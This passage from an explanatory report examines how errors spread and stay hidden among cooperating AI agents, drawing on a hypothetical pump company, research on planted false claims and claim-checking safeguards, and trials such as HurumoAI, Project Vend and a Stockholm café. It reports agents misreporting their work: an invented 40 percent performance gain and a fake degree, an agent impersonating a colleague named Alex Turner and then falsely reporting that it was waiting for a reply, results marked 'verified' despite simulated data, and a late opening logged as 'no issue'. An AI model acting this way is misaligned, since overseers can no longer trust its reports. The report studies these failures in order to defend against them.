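The 100 percent figures probably overstate the danger from ordinary mistakes, because the notice was in the agent's standing instructions, which agents are supposed to follow. When the researchers put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy, it reached the final result in 85 to 100 percent of runs in five frameworks and in 32 to 52 percent in the sixth. Presenting it as an urgent security fix worked about as well.

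The pump company has set up its other agents to act on the status field, so "firm order" in that field has some of the same authority as "per company policy", even though nobody is attacking the company. I would expect the agents to give it more weight than a stray remark in a chat.

Xie and colleagues do not name the language model behind these agents, so it is hard to say how a current model would do. They also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time, but their evidence is thin. They found that 1.0 rounds of contaminated work had piled up before an early intervention and 3.9 before a late one. That count would almost inevitably be higher for a later intervention, and it does not show that late corrections fail. The claim is still plausible. Before the purchasing agent acts, fixing the false order means editing one field. A week later, someone has to cancel parts, reopen the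 production schedule and withdraw a revenue forecast.

### Predicting the whole from its parts

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, use measurements of single agents to try to predict how a company's relay will handle an error. Their model is called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

To measure how an error spreads, REPA runs the same task twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A separate language model compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed. From many such pairs, REPA estimates how changes in upstream messages combine to change each agent's input, and how much of that change carries through to the agent's output. It then multiplies these effects along each path from the planted error to the final answer and adds up the results.

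Here is a small case with invented numbers. An error changes the sales agent's input by 1.0, and 90 percent of the change appears in its record. The forecasting agent reads the record and passes on half of the change, so its forecast shifts by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The finance agent reads both documents, giving the sales record a weight of 0.4 and the forecast a weight of 0.6, and passes on 80 percent of the combined change. The error reaches its report by two paths:

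- Straight from the sales record: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288.
- Through the forecast: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.216.

The report therefore changes by 0.504. If the company replaced the forecasting agent with one that passes on none of the error, the second path would disappear, but the report would still change by 0.288, more than half the original amount. Halving the sales agent's response would reduce the change slightly more, to 0.252, because both paths start with that agent.

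The full REPA model tracks four kinds of error: factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance. Each multiplier becomes a four-by-four table because one kind of error in an agent's input can cause another kind in its output. For example, a factual error can lead to an irrelevant answer. If agents exchange several rounds of messages, REPA treats each turn as a separate step so that the paths never loop.

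### How well REPA predicts

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows, including a simple sequence, a debate, a hierarchy and a mesh in which agents read one another's work. They used three models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters. The main task was answering questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking of the test conditions. The correlation was 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the steps in between and predicted the change in the final answer directly from the planted error, so the structure of the workflow is useful for prediction.

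REPA is much worse at predicting how large the damage will be. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. Across ten subject areas, this average ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. A company could reasonably use such a model to decide which of two workflows to worry about first, but not to guarantee that an error will stay small.

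The scoring is also a problem, because the language model that compared the runs received a description of the planted error, though it was told not to treat the description as evidence. A later check of the scoring method used a different procedure, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this check does not validate the earlier scores.

In the same experiments, a factual error lowered average accuracy across the workflows by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when it reached all the agents that read the shared input, and by about 2 to 4 points when it reached only one agent. This simpler result may matter more to the pump company.

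The small loss is good news for companies whose agents can consult separate sources. It also suggests a risk in the shared company model that Dorsey and Botha propose. That model reduces hand-offs, but a false record in it reaches every agent. The pump company has a similar weakness even without a shared model, because only the sales agent reads the customer's email and later agents don't have the original to check against.

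### What an error amplification of 17.2 means

Companies can also choose how to connect their agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, agents work separately and the system combines their outputs. A centralized team has an orchestrator, a decentralized team lets agents talk directly, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets agents talk directly.

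Error amplification was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. The first figure is better understood as accumulation, in which several agents make their own mistakes and nothing removes them before the system combines the results. Kim and colleagues attribute it to unchecked propagation, but independent agents exchange no messages, so none can adopt another's error.

The 17.2 figure also cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. On a financial benchmark, a centralized team performed 81 percent better than the single agent. If performance there is a success rate, the single agent must have failed at least 44 percent of the time, and no team could fail much more than twice as often. Kim and colleagues call the measure "trace-level", which refers to errors in the record of the agents' steps, and many of those errors need not ruin the final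 answer.

A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) helps interpret the figure. Suppose *n* agents each do a separate part of a job, each errs with probability *p*, and one surviving error spoils the result. The job then fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most *np*. With four agents and a 1 percent error rate, the job fails 3.9 percent of the time. An amplification of 17.2, meaning that the job fails 17.2 times as often as a single agent errs, would take at least 18 agents.

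If an orchestrator catches a share *d* of the errors, each agent's effective error rate falls to *p*(1 − *d*). A drop from 17.2 to 4.4 would correspond to catching roughly 74 percent of them. This estimate is rough because the theorem is about the number of spoiled results, while Kim and colleagues count errors in traces.

Together with the planted notices, these figures suggest that an orchestrator stops many of its workers' errors but spreads its own to everyone. A company that uses one should therefore focus most of its checking on what the orchestrator reads and sends.

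On a planning task in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team performed worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. The pump company's relay looks more like that task than like financial analysis that agents can divide into parts. One agent that followed the order from the email to the parts list might do better than five agents passing it along, but the company would have to give that agent access to sales, purchasing and production at once.

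### Do agents correct one another?

But some evidence suggests that errors shrink as they pass through more agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers split the answers into single claims and used a "hallucination score" to measure how poorly reference facts supported them.

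In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, meaning that later answers contained fewer unsupported claims. Of the individual claims traced from one agent to the next, 35 percent were classified as corrected, 19 percent as weakened, 21 percent as surviving errors, and 7 percent as worse. Most of the rest disappeared, including some that had been true. But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

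The order of the models makes this result hard to interpret. The published averages are exactly what they would be if GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always went third. The score may therefore fall because LLaMA-3-70B writes answers that score better on this measure, whatever it reads first. A separate comparison of different orders suggests that this explains only part of the fall. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, which was worse than with LLaMA-3-70B last but better than the 0.417 for a single agent. Accuracy in those chains was almost the same as for a single agent.

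So agents can correct one another, at least on topics like these. All three models learned about DNA in training, and a later agent can check an earlier answer against what it learned. But their training didn't cover whether this customer has won its tender. The purchasing agent could suspect that 4,000 is unusually high for a company that sells 1,000 a month, but it would need the email or a phone call to replace the false claim with the true one.

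Letting an agent look up documents also improved accuracy more than adding agents did. A single agent with document access scored 0.815 for accuracy, compared with 0.769 for the three-agent chain, although the single agent's hallucination score was higher, at 0.352.

### Will stronger models solve the problem?

Stronger models should help because they make fewer errors and are better at noticing when a number makes no sense. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent got more than about 45 percent of a task right. A company with a very capable agent might therefore need fewer hand-offs between agents, which would give errors fewer chances to spread.

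The evidence on resistance to planted errors is less encouraging. The largest Qwen model was the most accurate in every workflow without a planted error, but its accuracy in teams still fell by 21 to 33 percentage points when the error reached all the agents that read the shared input. Part of that drop reflects its higher starting accuracy, which left more room to fall. The drop also varied by workflow: with the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent in the mesh but only from 34 to 28 percent in the workflow with feedback.

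None of these experiments settles what the best current models would do. The Qwen models are small or medium-sized, and one dates from 2024. LLaMA-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 are also old. The GPT-6 models in Liu's puzzles lost less in a chain than weaker models did, but they still lost something. Those puzzles also tested forgetting more than false claims.

More capability helps most when the agent has something to check its information against. Mollick's agent caught a wrong project number in his email, presumably because it had access to the right one. The pump company's finance agent receives a complete record that agrees with the forecast, the parts order and the production schedule. A very intelligent person with only those four documents might well believe the order was real too.

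### Stopping errors between agents

The most obvious remedy is to have each agent review its own messages before sending them. Xie and colleagues compared this with their own tool, which intercepts messages between agents and splits them into individual claims. The tool checks each claim against a record of confirmed ones, forwards those the record supports, and sends contradictions back to the agent for rewriting. For claims that are neither supported nor contradicted, the company chooses how much checking to do. The fast setting forwards them with a warning, the balanced setting verifies those from influential agents such as orchestrators, and the strict setting tries to verify them all.

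The researchers also tested two existing kinds of safeguard: a filter that blocks whole messages it classifies as unsafe, and a guard that controls which agent may act next. The table shows averages across three frameworks and three ways of planting a false claim. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and their number roughly determines the cost.

| Safeguard | Final results free of the planted error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
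|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim checking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim checking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim checking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

Self-review did worst when the planted claim looked like company policy, keeping fewer than 6 percent of final results clean in each of the three frameworks. The filter and the routing guard kept more results clean, but mostly by stopping the work. The fast version of claim checking seems to offer the best tradeoff, since the strict version uses almost three times as many tokens to produce about five more usable results in a hundred.

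Detecting errors helped little when the tool could not block messages. When Xie and colleagues removed the blocking step and left the rest of the tool in place, only 3.1 percent of results were clean, compared with 2.2 percent with no safeguard. A company that logs suspicious claims but lets them through should expect similar results.

Yu and colleagues tested where to direct help when there isn't enough for every agent. In one test, they switched off some agents' functions and used REPA to choose one agent to repair. The repair raised accuracy from about 17 to 31 percent, close to the undamaged workflow's 32 percent. In another, they gave retrieved documents only to the agent REPA picked. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16 percent more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used far more tokens and did clearly better with only one of the three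 models. Neither test involved a planted falsehood, so the results show that placement matters, but not that these repairs would stop a falsehood.

Claim checking also depends on what the tool treats as confirmed. If the pump company gives the tool the customer's email, the tool has a good chance of catching "firm order" at the first hand-off. If the tool treats the sales record as confirmed, it will pass every later message that agrees with that record. When the sales manager's assistant agent reports that the tender is still undecided, the tool will flag the report as a contradiction and send it back for correction.

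## Why errors stay hidden

A hidden error is one that already affects decisions but that no responsible person has noticed. The false order at the pump company becomes a hidden error when the purchasing agent buys parts for it. It stays hidden even if an agent notices the problem, as long as nobody responsible for sales, purchasing or production hears about it. A wrong entry in a record that nobody uses is not yet a hidden error. Neither is a mistake that the responsible manager knows about and conceals, which needs a different remedy.

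An error can stay hidden for three reasons:

- No signal exists. Suppose the customer had called the order firm before its own board approved the purchase. Nothing in the pump company's files would contradict the record, and an agent could read all of them without learning anything.
- A signal exists, but nobody reads it or acts on it. The customer's email still contains the "if", but only the sales agent ever opens it.
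- A false signal indicates that all is well. The order software marks the record "validated" because every field is complete, and a manager who sees the mark stops looking.

More careful reading helps only when a signal exists but nobody has read it. If there is no signal, someone has to create one, for instance by phoning the customer. A false signal is probably the hardest to deal with, because the manager has already checked and been reassured by it.

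### Failed runs in which the evidence was already there

The most detailed evidence on hidden errors among agents comes from Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), who traced 95 failed runs from the first error to the final failure in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The runs came from two public collections of failures by multi-agent systems. Who&When, which holds 184 failed attempts at questions of the kind people give an assistant with web access, supplied 88 of them. The rest came from a collection of 19 logs, some of them from programming tasks. The researchers left out seven very long logs, got through 96 runs within their budget, and dropped one that turned out to have a correct answer. The sample is not random, though its Who&When runs are about as long as those in the full collection.

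An instance of Anthropic's Claude read each log in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. The form recorded where the error entered, where agents reused it, where the failure became visible, and whether anything before that point contradicted it. No person filled in the form for the same runs, so nobody knows how often a human reader would agree with Claude. In 59 percent of the Who&When runs, Claude's starting point for the error was within one step of the step that human labelers had earlier marked as decisive.

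Errors usually entered early. In the typical Who&When run, the error appeared 18 percent of the way through. Across all 95 runs, the median distance between the error and the visible failure was five hops. A hop is one reuse of the wrong information, and a single agent can reuse its own mistake, so five hops may involve fewer than five hand-offs. In a common path, one agent's plan contained a false belief, which the agent sent to another agent that acted on it.

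In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. The table shows what happened to that evidence. The count of one run in which no agent saw the evidence was calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| Evidence against the error | Runs |
|---|---|
| None in the log | 27 |
| In an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
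| An agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| In the log, but no agent saw it | 1 |

Most of these failures happened because a signal went unread or unused, and a little over a quarter because the signal was missing. In one run, an agent assigned to verify the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. At the pump company, the equivalent would be a finance agent that writes "customer's order not attached" in a comment field but still adds the revenue to the forecast.

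These figures rely on hindsight. Claude knew that each run had failed when it read the log, which made contradicting evidence much easier to spot than it was for an agent with dozens of other observations in front of it.

Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, or 31 percent. The agent that had made the error or its orchestrator flagged it in 17 of those runs, a tool or a verifying agent in nine, and another agent in three. In 14 more runs, an agent only expressed doubt, with a phrase like "please verify", and nobody followed up. None of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the orchestrator noticed that the team was repeating steps without progress and made a new plan, but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

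The study can't show that agents catch a third of their errors and fix none, because it includes only failed runs. For each run, Claude recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the failure. This excluded any error the agents had fixed, so the count of complete repairs was bound to be close to zero. The researchers found several repaired errors when they looked into why human labelers had picked an earlier step than Claude. The study is better evidence about why the failed runs failed. Missing information was usually not the cause, since the agents mostly had what they needed.

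It also found runs that had crashed but still gave a final answer. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, and the orchestrator stopped. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, which would have looked to a user like any other result. The researchers found the crashes with a simple text search, so this finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. The human labelers had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25 runs.

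An ordinary status message can mislead. In another log, an agent in a simulated software company needed a file location from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. That is a normal project update, and a manager with thirty such updates would have no reason to open that one.

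The collections date from 2025, and none of the runs involved people or a real business. The agents therefore lacked signals that a company has, such as customer complaints and supplier invoices. The main evidence about errors in a more company-like setting comes from a handful of trials in which agents ran a company.

### HurumoAI and the invented progress report

*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, a startup that the journalist Evan Ratliff founded as an experiment and documented on his podcast, *Shell Game*. Ratliff was chief executive alongside an agent called Kyle. Other agents served as heads of technology, marketing and human resources and as a junior sales associate. The agents ran on Lindy.AI, a platform that gives agents email addresses, phone numbers and accounts on the messaging service Slack. The article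 doesn't name the underlying models.

The technology agent once reported in detail that mobile performance was up 40 percent, although nobody had done any development work. An agent named Kyle claimed a Stanford degree he did not have and a seven-figure investment that nobody had made. Anything an agent made up went into its memory, and from then on the agent recalled it as true.

Because of the memory, Ratliff would have received the same figure if he had doubted the 40 percent and asked again a week later, and two matching answers look like confirmation. The pump company's sales record has the same flaw, since anyone who checks the forecast against it will find that the two agree.

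Ratliff estimated that about 10 percent of what the agents told him was completely made up. If that is roughly right, he had to check all of every 100 reports to find the 10 made-up ones, because he didn't know which they were. He found that being the only human executive made more work for him, although managing agents was in some ways easier than managing people. In a highly structured setting, the agents produced a working prototype within three months. By May 2026 the company's app had some users and no revenue.

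Ratliff, a journalist, was inside the company, and his account shows that an AI agent can report work that never happened. It doesn't show how common such reports are, because the 10 percent figure is an impression from an interview, and a podcast is more likely to feature an invented Stanford degree than an accurate weekly summary. It also leaves open whether a newer model would have done the same.

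### Project Vend and a manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, ran a longer trial with better records. In the first phase, a single agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. By December 2025, the shop had expanded to New York and London and rarely lost money in a given week.

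In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund or store credit cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount cost only part of it. A dashboard that showed only discounts and giveaways would have hidden these losses and made the results look excellent.

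Cash, the manager agent, refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89 percent of the total. Some of those customers may have deserved a refund, so the approvals weren't necessarily mistakes. Still, Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Cash's management. It attributes the two agents' shared blind spots to their running on the same model.

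In one case, an employee asked the shop to lock in a price for a large delivery of onions in January. Claudius and Cash both responded favorably, and Cash began working out the terms. Then another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. The models may well have come across the law in training, since it is something of a curiosity, but nothing in their routine made either of them look it up.

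The two agents' conversations also produced misleading signs of success. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Cash had been chatting all night. One message from Cash celebrated a rise from $0 to $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", and Claudius replied that this was perfect. Anyone who counted messages or looked for agreement between manager and employee would have concluded that the team was working well.

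Anthropic reported that making Claudius follow procedures was among the changes that helped most. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. The quoted prices rose and the delivery times lengthened, but both became more realistic. But Anthropic also changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the staffing during the trial, and customers had grown tired of haggling, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the procedures.

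Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try to break the system. According to To Vima, within days Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and the reporters had staged a successful boardroom coup against Cash, its manager. Because the reporters were deliberately manipulating the system, the test is little evidence of how it handles ordinary mistakes in a normal week. It does show that Cash provided little protection when someone fed Claudius false information.

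### The café in Stockholm

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge, with a budget of about $21,000. People made the coffee, and the agent was responsible for nearly everything else, Brooks (2026) reports in *The barista is human* for the Associated Press. Fortune (2026) describes the company's usual set-up as a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. This set-up is one of the few public cases of a relay between agents in a real business.

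Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, got a lot right. It arranged electricity, internet and a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers, and hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports revenue of 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700, in the first two weeks.

"Boomed" is a generous word. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) described much the same weeks as a slide toward bankruptcy, because the café had spent over $16,000 to make $5,700. Both writers had accurate figures, but revenue was misleading without spending, as it would be in a report to the pump company's executives.

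Many of Mona's purchases made no sense, including 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. The agent also once placed ten orders with the same supplier in 48 hours. A member of Andon Labs' staff blamed the limited context window, because Mona no longer took earlier orders into account once they dropped out of it. Those orders were presumably still recorded in emails and supplier accounts that the agent didn't check. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of 120 eggs ordered for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes meant for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", where customers could see them.

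These errors were soon discovered because the people who unpacked the orders knew there was no stove. Errors in the agent's plans were harder to see. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the agent booked an event for 150 people and did not tell the staff. The baristas had no way to know about it until somebody mentioned it or the guests arrived. At the pump company, a warehouse worker who unloads parts for 4,000 pumps will see only that the delivery matches the purchase order.

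The café's later results are mixed. *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* (פוהורילס, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that the café spent about $38,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and took in about $9,000. Andon Labs then switched the agent to GPT-5.5, which reduced the excess orders. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the agent cost as much to run as the café made in sales, or more. The better model seems to have fixed the excess napkin orders without making the café profitable, though many new cafés run by people also lose money.

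The same company's shop in San Francisco gives a clearer example of a false signal. An agent called Luna wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and let one employee arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Luna gave warnings and extra training, but took further action only after people at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy. In July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee reported a half-hour delay, gave no further update, and opened the shop 91 minutes late. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna logged this as "no issue". An owner who relied on the log would have thought the shop had opened roughly on time.

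Andon Labs calls the café a controlled environment for finding failures, not a commercial venture, according to PYMNTS, so it has far more reason to publicize the mistake with the eggs than a month of correct bread orders. No human manager ran a similar café for comparison. Every story from these trials is also about an error that someone found. The articles would not mention a bad price Mona agreed to for milk if nobody had compared it with another supplier's.

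### Errors that several agents make together

How much it helps to add reviewers to catch these errors depends on how often agents make correlated errors, meaning errors that several agents make together because they share a model, data or instructions. Unlike error propagation, correlated errors can arise between agents that never exchange a message.

In the earlier calculation, four checks that each catch 30 percent of errors let 24 percent through if they fail independently and 70 percent if they all miss the same errors.

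For a case in between, suppose that four agents at the pump company check 100 false orders, of which 40 have something visibly odd about them, such as a delivery date in the past. Each check catches 75 percent of the odd ones. The other 60 are complete and plausible, and none of the checks catches any of them. Each check taken alone still catches 0.75 × 40 = 30 of the 100 orders, exactly as before, but the four together do much worse:

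| | Caught if failures are independent | Caught if 60 orders look right to every check |
|---|---|---|
| First check | 30 | 30 |
| Second check | 21 | 7.5 |
| Third check | 14.7 | 1.9 |
| Fourth check | 10.3 | 0.5 |
| False orders remaining | 24 | 60 |

The right-hand column would also reassure a manager. Sixty false orders remain after the fourth check, but that check finds almost nothing, so the records seem nearly clean. She would see the same counts if there had been only 40 false orders at the start and each check had caught three-quarters of those remaining. She can't tell from the results which situation she is in. To find out, she would have to compare a sample of records with the customers' emails, or plant some false orders and see how many the agents catch.

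*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Gradient Institute, covers companies that control all their own agents, as the pump company does. It points out that individually safe agents are not necessarily safe together. Two of the six failure modes it describes matter here. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging for themselves, and reach a false consensus.

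The remedy depends on which failure occurred. If the finance agent accepted the order only because four colleagues had, the company can hide their verdicts from it. That won't help if the agent would have accepted the order anyway. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulations to limited real use, and combining several kinds of evidence, because no single test of a group of agents is very reliable yet. They set out to identify risks and ways to measure them, so they don't estimate how often either failure occurs.

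### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they measured how often each pair among 71 models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the three wrong answers. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten answers per question, the average was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for guessing.

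Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same basic architecture. But on the larger set of models, each factor added only about 7 percentage points of agreement. Most of the agreement remained even between models from different companies with different architectures. More accurate models also agreed more on their remaining errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A buyer who picks the two most accurate models may therefore get less independence than they would expect from two different brands.

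These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong. The second model may have correctly answered many of the questions the first one missed, so the figures do not mean that it misses 60 percent of the first one's errors. Multiple-choice tests also make shared mistakes more likely, because test writers include wrong answers that look right. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly can also be counted as making the same error. Business records have no list of tempting wrong answers, though "would want about 4,000 pumps" is arguably easy to misread in one particular way.

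It seems rare for every model in a large group to choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, a 2024 paper, found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on only one of those questions, and 36 did so on six more.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent.

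The majority vote was wrong on 15.7 percent of the questions, while all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6 percent. In about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, at least one other model was right. This suggests that checking the source whenever models disagree would be better than taking a vote. Fifteen models of uneven quality might disagree too often for this to be practical, but a company could try it with two or three.

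### Can agents replace human reviewers?

Figures in Wang and colleagues' study favor agent reviewers. For each failed run, Claude judged which kinds of control would have caught the error. An independent judge that reads the evidence the working agent ignored would have caught it in 74 percent of runs, the highest share, compared with 33 percent for human review. An agent can read an entire log in the time a person needs for the first page, and human reviewers also miss things. But these figures are a language model's judgments, and nobody reran the tasks with either kind of reviewer to test them.

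In 44 of the same 95 runs, an agent or a checking step verified something that was wrong. The problem began with made-up information in 16 of those runs and with a bad decision in another 16. In six, the team had received a garbled version of the task, so the reviewer could confirm that an answer was correct for that version even though it didn't fit the original task. A purchasing reviewer at the pump company could make the same mistake by checking only that the parts match the production plan.

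Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was stronger when the judge and the judged model came from the same company or model family. Judges also gave too little credit to more accurate models. So if a company saves money by having an old, cheap model check a new one, the old model may also reject some of the new model's correct answers.

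People share blind spots too, especially if they trained together or report to the same boss. None of these studies has human and agent reviewers check the same work, so they don't settle how the two compare. In the trials, human reviewers were often useful because of very ordinary knowledge. A barista had seen the kitchen, and Ratliff knew that nobody had written any code. At the pump company, the sales manager may have had lunch with the customer last week and heard that a rival is favored to win the tender, which no agent will find in the files.

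Agents seem likely to take over reviews that depend on reading written records, because people do this work slowly and often skip it. They are poor substitutes for human reviewers when the deciding fact was never written down.

### Checking against source records

Companies can make their reviewers more independent by using a model from another developer, giving the reviewer different instructions, or withholding the first agent's conclusion. Each should help a little. Based on Kim and colleagues' figures, changing only the developer would not help much. It would hardly help at all in the pump example, because models from five different companies would all read the same incorrect "firm order, 4,000" in the sales record.

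Giving the reviewer a different source helps more. The basic technique, which accountants call reconciliation, is to compare two separately produced records of the same thing and investigate every difference. Companies have long reconciled their books with their bank statements. The pump company could compare every firm order in its sales records with the signed purchase orders it has received from customers. An ordinary program, with no language model, could do this overnight and list the order for 4,000 pumps as unmatched.

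In the earlier example, about 60 of the 100 false orders remained after four similar checks. A fifth check of the same kind would catch about 0.1 more orders, while a reconciliation that caught half of those remaining would catch 30.

The trials and the study of failed runs both suggest that checking agents' claims helps expose errors. Project Vend improved after Claudius had to look up prices before quoting them, and checking the code would have exposed HurumoAI's 40 percent figure. Wang and colleagues also considered a rule that agents may not store a claim without a source. Claude judged this kind of control to be the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 runs, more than any other control, and in most of those 20 an agent had made something up. Nobody has tested this or the other controls on the failed runs.

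Reconciliation works only if the two records are separate. If the sales agent writes the sales record and also files the customer's email under "purchase orders", the program will find a match, and the company will have another false sign that the order is firm. The program also compares only what its instructions cover. A signed letter for 4,000 pumps "subject to award of the tender" would pass a check for a signature and a quantity. And if the customer's own staff have called the order firm too early, all the documents will match, and only a conversation will reveal the problem.

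Somebody also has to resolve the mismatches. A company with 200 orders a day and a 3 percent mismatch rate would have six unmatched orders every morning, most of them probably harmless, such as a purchase order that arrived a day late. If the company lets an agent resolve them, the agent needs access to the customer's documents and the authority to hold an order. Otherwise it may acknowledge the problem and carry on, as the agents did in 19 of the failed runs.

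## What human oversight requires and how it weakens

Human oversight means a person's real ability to notice a problem, understand it and change the outcome in time. A company doesn't have it just because an employee clicks "approve" somewhere in the process. Four conditions have to hold together:

- Information. The person sees what she needs to judge the case. For the 4,000 pumps, that means the customer's email as well as the order record.
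- Understanding. She knows what the information means. A new clerk could read "if we win the tender" without realizing that most bidders lose.
- Authority. She can stop or change the action, even when a colleague wants it to go ahead.
- Time. She has long enough to examine the case, and her decision comes before the harm.

Human oversight is inadequate if any one of its requirements is missing. For example, a production planner who has read the relevant email and understands tenders, but has no power to hold the parts order, can't stop the parts from arriving. In 1997, the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control that comes from having information. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. A manager who approves whatever an agent drafts keeps the formal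 authority, but much of the real authority moves to the agent.

An approver can also overestimate how much she has seen. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of AI in financial research, measures the gap between what a model can find in a document and what affects its judgment. A model may quote the right clause from a hundred-page filing without taking it into account in its recommendation, though a user who sees the quote will reasonably assume that it did. For example, the pump company's forecasting agent could quote the customer's "if" and still forecast 4,000 pumps.

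### Approval, monitoring and audit

Companies use the word "oversight" for arrangements that give people very different powers. Requiring a person to approve each action is the only arrangement that can prevent all of the harm, but it means each order has to wait for a clerk to accept it.

Under monitoring, the agents act immediately while a person watches and can stop them. How much harm this prevents depends on how quickly that person notices a problem. If the retailer's false refund notices went out at a steady pace, stopping them after ten minutes instead of nearly six hours would have prevented about 97 percent of them. Entrepreneur recounts a second case from the same monitoring vendor. An employee of an electronics company used AI to set and post prices, and a mistake in the prompt put a flagship device on sale at 85 percent off. The company corrected the price only after three hours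 and more than 700 orders.

An audit happens afterwards and usually covers only a sample. The auditor often has the best information, since she can collect the emails, phone the customer and spend a week on it. But by then the parts for the 4,000 pumps are already in the warehouse, so her audit gives nobody control over this order, though it can improve how the company handles the next one.

The 17 percent of managers in the Wharton survey who rely on monitoring or sample checks therefore include some who could stop an agent within minutes and others who might not learn of its mistake until the following month.

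### Cigna's sign-off of claim denials

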